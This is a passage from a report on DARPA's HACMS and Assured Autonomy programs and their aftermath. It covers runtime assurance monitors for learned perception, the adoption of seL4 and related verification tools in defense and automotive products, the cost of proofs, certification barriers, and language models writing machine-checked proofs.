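To enforce a minimum altitude, the filter can require that h, the aircraft's height above the minimum, never fall faster than 0.1h per second. At 1,000 meters above the minimum, the pilot may descend at up to 100 meters per second, but at 100 meters above it, only at 10. As long as the aircraft can carry out the filter's commands, h may shrink but never reaches zero. The filter also needs a value for h. If a neural network estimated h from camera images, the filter's guarantee would again depend on an assumed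 limit on perception error.

Work on learned perception has concentrated on networks that estimate the uncertainty of their own predictions. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) estimate an aircraft's position and orientation from pictures of the runway. They write that meeting aviation's robustness and safety requirements remains a major challenge.

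During landing, a monitor can check the vision system's estimates against the runway's known size and shape. Many perception tasks have no such reference. The runway's four corners give eight coordinates in the image, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns. If no position and orientation fits all eight coordinates within their stated uncertainty, at least one coordinate is wrong, and the monitor can reject the estimate. The monitor would miss an error that moved all the corners consistently, such as mistaking a parallel runway of the same size for the right one.

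*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports more extensive trials of a system that uses cameras to avoid other aircraft. Its developers first tested it on its flight hardware with realistic simulated camera images, then flew it for about 80 hours at two outdoor sites. As with the HACMS flight tests, that is too little time to reveal a rare failure. Simulation can provide many more encounters, but its images only approximate what the camera will see in flight.

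## What reached practice

Research agencies often report that a technology has "transitioned", which can mean almost anything from a free download to a weapon in service. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, for example, many of the agency's tools have moved to the armed services "for further maturation and operational use". Four degrees of transition make such claims easier to compare:

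- *Published tool:* people outside the program can get the tool and use it.
- *Follow-on research:* somebody pays to develop the method further.
- *Trial:* engineers apply the method to a military or commercial system to find out whether it works there.
- *Routine use:* a product in ordinary service depends on it.

Work from HACMS has reached the first three degrees. There is good evidence of the fourth only for seL4, which predates the program. For Assured Autonomy, there is evidence of published tools and follow-on research, but the only known trials are the program's own demonstrations.

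### Published tools from HACMS

The air team released the SMACCMCopter's code under an open-source license, and seL4's developers had released the kernel in 2014. A published tool can still become useless within a few years if nobody adapts it to new compilers and processors. The clearest evidence of upkeep is for seL4, which had a new release in 2026, and for AGREE, which Rockwell Collins' successor still uses. In a May 2025 presentation, Collins Aerospace (2025) showed the tools that its team was using in PROVERS, a later DARPA program. Many differ from those of HACMS:

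| Task | HACMS air team | PROVERS team, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the architecture | AADL | AADL or SysML v2, a general modeling language |
| Prove system claims from contracts | AGREE | AGREE and GUMBO |
| Generate code from the model | Trusted Build | HAMR |
| Write components | Ivory | Rust |
| Prove components correct | Model checkers and interactive provers | Verus, Isabelle and Rocq |
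| Isolate components | seL4 with CAmkES | seL4 with Microkit |

The method has lasted better than the individual tools. The team still starts from an architecture model, proves system claims from contracts and runs the components on seL4. Rust has replaced Ivory for preventing memory errors, and far more programmers know Rust. HAMR replaces Trusted Build, the weakest part of the HACMS build chain. Collins lists proofs that HAMR's output corresponds to the model, while most of Trusted Build had no such proof. HAMR can also produce versions of a system for Linux and the Java virtual machine, so engineers can presumably try a design on an ordinary computer before moving it to seL4.

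### Follow-on research: CASE and PROVERS

The air team's leaders went on to DARPA's Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) program. CASE aimed to design resistance to attack into a system from the start, whereas HACMS had mostly retrofitted existing vehicles. According to *Thank you Collins, Bronze sponsor of the seL4 Summit 2025*, a notice on the seL4 forum, the work included a framework for verified initialization and configuration of systems on seL4. Initialization and configuration turn a diagram of components into a running system, and the proofs about these steps were incomplete when HACMS ended.

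PROVERS (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems) addresses the work of repairing proofs when software changes, which HACMS mostly avoided. A proof applies to one version of a program. If an engineer changes a function, any proof step that relied on its old behavior may fail and need repair. The HACMS teams included the experts who had written the proofs, but a military aircraft may stay in service for decades, and the engineers who update its software have usually never written a proof. According to DARPA's *PROVERS*, the program's official page, the tools should guide these engineers toward designs that are easy to prove correct and should reduce the repair work.

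Collins leads one of the teams. ASDNews' *BAE to Aid Secure DoD Software Development* (2024) describes the contract under which BAE Systems joined. BAE supplies a system relevant to the Defense Department that the toolmakers can use to show how formal methods fit into development and certification. BAE's software engineers then comment on whether the tools are usable.

An early result from Collins Aerospace (2025) resembles the start of the Little Bird retrofit. The team ran RapidEdge, its software for letting several drones carry out a mission together, unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computer hardware. On the helicopter, the security gains came only after this step. The RapidEdge result is therefore good evidence that the method's first step carries over to other software, and it suggests that each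 new product has to start the process from the beginning.

PROVERS is one of many successors. A timeline in a talk that DARPA (2025) cleared for public release lists at least eight resilient-software programs besides HACMS. One of them, SafeDocs, built tools for generating secure parsers, which convert incoming data into a form the rest of the program can use.

### Trials on other systems

HACMS researchers began looking for users in Phase 3. They studied small ground robots, kits that make military trucks autonomous, the operator screens of shipboard control systems, satellites and networked weapons. According to Fisher and colleagues, every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies could help, and some also applied them to part of the system. The best documented case is the Army truck that ran on seL4. DARPA later wrote that it had applied the HACMS tools successfully to satellites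 and self-driving convoy trucks, but gave no details of how either performed.

Fisher and colleagues hoped that these studies would lead military buyers to demand proofs of correctness. Companies would acquire the skills to win those contracts, then use them for civilian products such as insulin pumps. Congress took one step in this direction with section 1657(c)(3) of the defense authorization act for 2019, which, as Fisher describes it, directs the Defense Department to study formal methods from programs such as HACMS. This requirement gives contractors little reason to hire people who can use those methods.

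Some later trials follow the HACMS pattern closely. One, described in an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, is Cyber-Hardened Satellite Software, a platform from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force Research Laboratory that runs on an operating system built on seL4. The engineering firm DornerWorks is writing a virtual machine monitor for it, so that a satellite builder can start with all the old flight software in one virtual machine and move the applications out one at a time. The system works after each move, so the builder could launch at any stage.

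DornerWorks has also put seL4 on the Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into dangerous places to look around. An enemy can easily pick it up and take it apart, so the modified version must also protect the data on board. HACMS excluded attackers with physical access, which would make no sense for this robot.

The 2017 truck trial seems to have changed ordinary practice little, judging by another abstract. Trusted Science and Technology is working on the software library that gives various Army ground vehicles their common robotic functions. The library runs on the Robot Operating System, which runs on Linux, and the company warns that an attacker could use a known Linux flaw to break in and crash a vehicle. Nine years earlier, the HACMS truck trial had demonstrated how to contain such an attack.

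### DARPA's campaign of 2025

*DARPA touts 'formal methods' for nipping cyber disasters in the bud* (Albon, 2025) reported in February 2025 that DARPA was pushing the armed forces to adopt its software tools more widely. The agency claimed that the tools could prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all present and future Defense Department systems. In June it gathered more than 300 people from government, industry and universities. Fisher, by then head of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, told them the agency was offering "tried-and-true technology that is ready for widespread adoption" (DARPA, *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders*, 2025).

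DARPA acknowledges that some formal methods require a high level of expertise, that the tools are less polished than ordinary ones, and that they take more time and effort at the start. It also reported that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives already used tools from its SafeDocs and Assured Micropatching programs. This is an example of routine use of later work, not of HACMS.

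The campaign's main trial is on the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025) announced it as the first project of the Resilient Software Systems Capstone, with the Army, the Navy and NASA to follow. A typical software upgrade on an older weapon can require 12 to 18 months of testing, which the trial aims to shorten. The tools build models of the software's behavior from the existing source code, check those models, and produce evidence for security approval and airworthiness. If engineers find errors while writing code, less work should remain for the final tests.

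This plan departs from the advice against verifying existing code that Fisher and colleagues drew from earlier projects. They found it easier to develop a program and its proof together, because programmers can then choose designs that are easy to prove correct. The Capstone tools may avoid the problem by proving weaker properties than seL4's developers did, but DARPA's announcement does not list the properties.

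The Air Force chose the MQ-9 partly because it expected fewer technical and cultural obstacles than with other aircraft. That is a sensible place to start, but success on the MQ-9 would be weaker evidence about harder cases, such as a fighter with many suppliers.

DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone*, the program's official page, says these projects are meant to find out how much resilience the tools add and how much money, time and expertise they take. So DARPA had declared the technology ready for widespread use before it had these figures for ordinary contractors. A smaller scheme, the Accelerator, pays toolmakers to work with defense companies for 18 months. A red team attacks each system before and after the tools are applied, as in HACMS, where this was the most informative feature. The Accelerator also measures the effort involved.

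HigherGov's *Resilient Software Systems (RSS) Accelerator* (2025), a commercial copy of the notice, gives November 5, 2025, as the deadline for offers. Each Capstone project lasts about 24 months, so the MQ-9 results would come in mid-2027 at the earliest. The Accelerator projects are on a similar schedule. In May 2026, DARPA (2026) asked for ideas on "graduated levels" of assurance that match a system's mission, cost and lifetime. This fits Fisher and colleagues' view that most software doesn't need a full proof.

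### Routine use of seL4

The clearest case of routine use is the ONVO L60, an electric car from the Chinese manufacturer NIO that went into mass production in September 2024 with an operating system based on seL4. *seL4 in Software-defined Vehicles* (Qu, 2024) describes how NIO's team grew from two or three people in 2021 or 2022 to about 40. NIO needed that many because seL4 leaves almost everything to other programs. The company had to write its own services for processes, memory, files, devices and networking, along with the standard interfaces that application programmers expect.

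The seL4 part of the software handles the car's body control, and NIO plans to extend it to other functions. Qu also says that more than 600,000 NIO cars run SkyOS, the company's family of operating systems. That number does not measure seL4's use, because NIO had been shipping other SkyOS systems since 2022 and the L60 had been in production for only a month.

The seL4 kernel is the only part of the HACMS argument that Qu reports using in the car. He describes no contracts on an architecture model, and he lists safety certification of the core services as future work. He also does not say which version of the kernel the car uses, and the proofs cover only some versions.

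Defense users have adopted seL4 as well. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) describes a secure communication device that evaluators had approved for defense use with information classified up to secret. A second device, which connects to networks of different classifications, was still under evaluation. In the summit abstracts, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says it has studied seL4 since 2016 and has built products and systems on it, but it does not name them. A presentation from a US Air Force software group, *Modernizing Software Verification* (Christianson), is a sign of interest in seL4 rather than use.

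HACMS deserves only part of the credit for these products. seL4's correctness proof predates the program, and Heiser and colleagues attribute the kernel's spread to its open-source release. But HACMS produced seL4's most famous demonstration and paid for some of the tools around the kernel. None of the product accounts describes the whole HACMS chain, from contracts on an architecture model to generated code on a verified kernel.

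### Assured Autonomy after the program

Assured Autonomy's main product was a set of tools for assuring systems with learned components. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* records that DARPA released the tools through CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems. DARPA also planned to release them through the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which was the Defense Department's AI office until the department merged it into a new office in 2022. A planned release is weak evidence that anyone in the military used the tools.

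The program's effect on research is easier to see. The charts list a competition for neural-network verification tools among its results, and the competition reached its seventh edition in 2026. Vanderbilt's NNV, a competing tool, also had a new version that year. DARPA followed the program with Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), announced in 2022, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning in the hope that such systems will be easier to assure than networks alone.

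DARPA's account of the 2020 demonstrations, the results in the charts and the later papers by the program's teams describe test vehicles and simulations. No fielded vehicle is publicly known to rely on the program's methods, though a military user might keep such a vehicle secret.

A manufacturer of civil aircraft would also face a gap in the rules on machine learning. For conventional software, it can offer a proof as evidence under DO-333, the formal methods supplement to the aviation standard DO-178C. Darren Cofer of Collins, who helped write DO-333, now sits on G-34, a committee of the engineering body SAE that is writing guidance on certifying machine learning aboard aircraft. According to the 2026 summit program, that guidance was still under development. The European regulator's guidelines on machine learning and the ASTM standard for runtime assurance cover parts of the problem. The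 ASTM approach is easier to apply, because the parts that need the most assurance can be conventional software.

### What proofs cost

Fisher and colleagues count 22 person-years for seL4, of which 13 went to its design, code and proof and nine to improving the developers' proof tools. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) gives 31.2, which probably includes more of the later security proofs.

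Huang and colleagues surveyed verified software that people actually use. They started with 65 candidates and kept the 32 that had both a mathematical proof of some required property and evidence of deployment. They could confirm that 21 of these were still active. The table shows six of the 32, with the effort per thousand lines calculated from their figures:

| System | Thousands of lines | Person-years | Person-years per thousand lines |
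|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | over 10 | 31.2 | about 3 |
| Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station | 150 | 250 | 1.7 |
| SHOLIS, for landing helicopters on ships | 27 | 19 | 0.7 |
| Control system for a Dutch tunnel | 37 | 8 | 0.2 |
| iFACTS, for British air traffic control | 250 | over 50 | over 0.2 |
| Eurofighter Typhoon | 35 | 1.5 | 0.04 |

The effort per line varies by a factor of about 70. The original 87,000 lines on the Little Bird's mission computer would have needed about 270 person-years at seL4's rate and about four at the Typhoon's. The projects proved different things with different tools and counted their effort differently, so these numbers can't be used to predict the effort a new project would need. They do show that seL4 is a poor basis for estimating the effort needed for verified software in general.

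The survey is also biased toward successful projects, because a project that ran out of money before deployment could not qualify. Its search ended in October 2021, so it missed later products such as NIO's car. All four aeronautics projects in the survey used Ada or its subset SPARK, which was designed for proving properties of programs. The air team used neither language to build its two aircraft, so aviation companies had been deploying verified software by methods other than the air team's.

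Fisher and colleagues argue that the cost of a proof should be compared with the cost of the errors it prevents. Safety-critical industries can estimate the cost of random failures, but nobody has a good estimate for attacks, because an intelligent enemy looks for the worst possible moment to exploit a flaw. Software companies have also rarely had to pay for the damage their errors cause. If the law made them liable, some proofs that look too expensive now would be a good investment.

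### Experts, speed and certification

A 2006 study estimated that fewer than 5,000 people in the world were experts in formal methods. Universities have since added courses, which Fisher and colleagues hoped would help. The shortage extends beyond people who can write proofs. Qu, of NIO, says the lack of developers with microkernel experience is a continuing problem, even though his team was using a finished kernel and not proving anything about it.

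Speed is a smaller obstacle to using verified software than is often assumed. A one-way message between programs took 227 processor cycles on the verified kernel seL4, about 10% more than the 206 it took on a comparable unverified kernel. Among the other verified programs that Fisher and colleagues list, a file system ran at 80% of the speed of its unverified counterpart, and a tool for checking untrusted browser code was faster than Google's. Verified programs tend to be slower because each special code path that developers add to speed up a common case needs its own proof, and developers usually stop adding them once the program is fast enough.

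Time is a bigger problem. A company that spends an extra year on a proof may lose its market to a competitor. Faster methods with weaker guarantees avoid this delay. Facebook's Infer, for example, checks a programmer's change in less than ten minutes, but only for a few kinds of error, such as using a null pointer. In an abstract for the 2026 workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, part of the verification conference CAV, Cofer writes that large technology companies now use formal methods in production at scale, but that defense and aerospace companies still face barriers.

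One of those barriers is certification. According to a panel at the 2026 seL4 Summit, regulators will not require formal verification until the tools, training and supply of experts are mature, but nobody will invest in these without a market, and the market will not grow until regulators require formal verification. A certified product also needs documents that a research kernel does not have. The company Kry10 has therefore written a safety manual that explains how to build a certifiable system on its seL4-based operating system.

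European law may help break the deadlock for operating systems. The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products sold in the European Union, will apply in full from December 2027. A product that follows one of 41 supporting standards will count as compliant. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation found that the draft standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification. The makers of a kernel with a proof of correctness would have received no credit for the proof, and would still have had to run a tool that looks for memory errors, which the proof already rules out. The drafters accepted her three additions, on functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but had not yet finished the standard.

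Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10 puts more of the blame on his own field. In his summit abstract, he calls the remaining obstacles largely self-inflicted and lists promises researchers could not keep, tools that are painful to use, and a habit of staying in the laboratory. The drawbacks DARPA lists support his complaint about the tools. He proposes helping customers through years of changes to their products, which is close to the aim of PROVERS.

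### Proofs written by AI

Language models could change these costs, because they can write both proofs and programs. An error in such a proof does little harm, because a prover such as Isabelle checks every step and rejects a bad proof, so nobody has to trust the model. Proof therefore suits language models better than most programming, where a subtle mistake can pass every test.

The evidence from HACMS's successors is still limited. Dehnel-Wild says that AI is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry for formal methods, but his company sells systems built on seL4. Within PROVERS, Collins Aerospace (2026) uses language models to write both parser specifications and code in memory-safe languages, and argues that people can inspect a specification more easily than the code. Neither reports how much effort a proof took with and without AI. The Accelerator's measurements of effort could supply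 such figures if some of its projects use language models.

Making proofs easier to write would also not remove all the work. If a model had written seL4's proof with no human effort, the developers would still have needed two person-years for the design and code, and time to decide what the kernel should do. A specification needs human review because a prover cannot detect a missing requirement. The contracts in the authenticated-command example lacked one, so they allowed an attacker to replay an old landing order.

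Automated proof writing would save even less for learned components, because a model can't prove a claim that nobody has been able to state. The engineers of the taxiing aircraft, for example, had no definition of "sees the runway" in terms of pixels.
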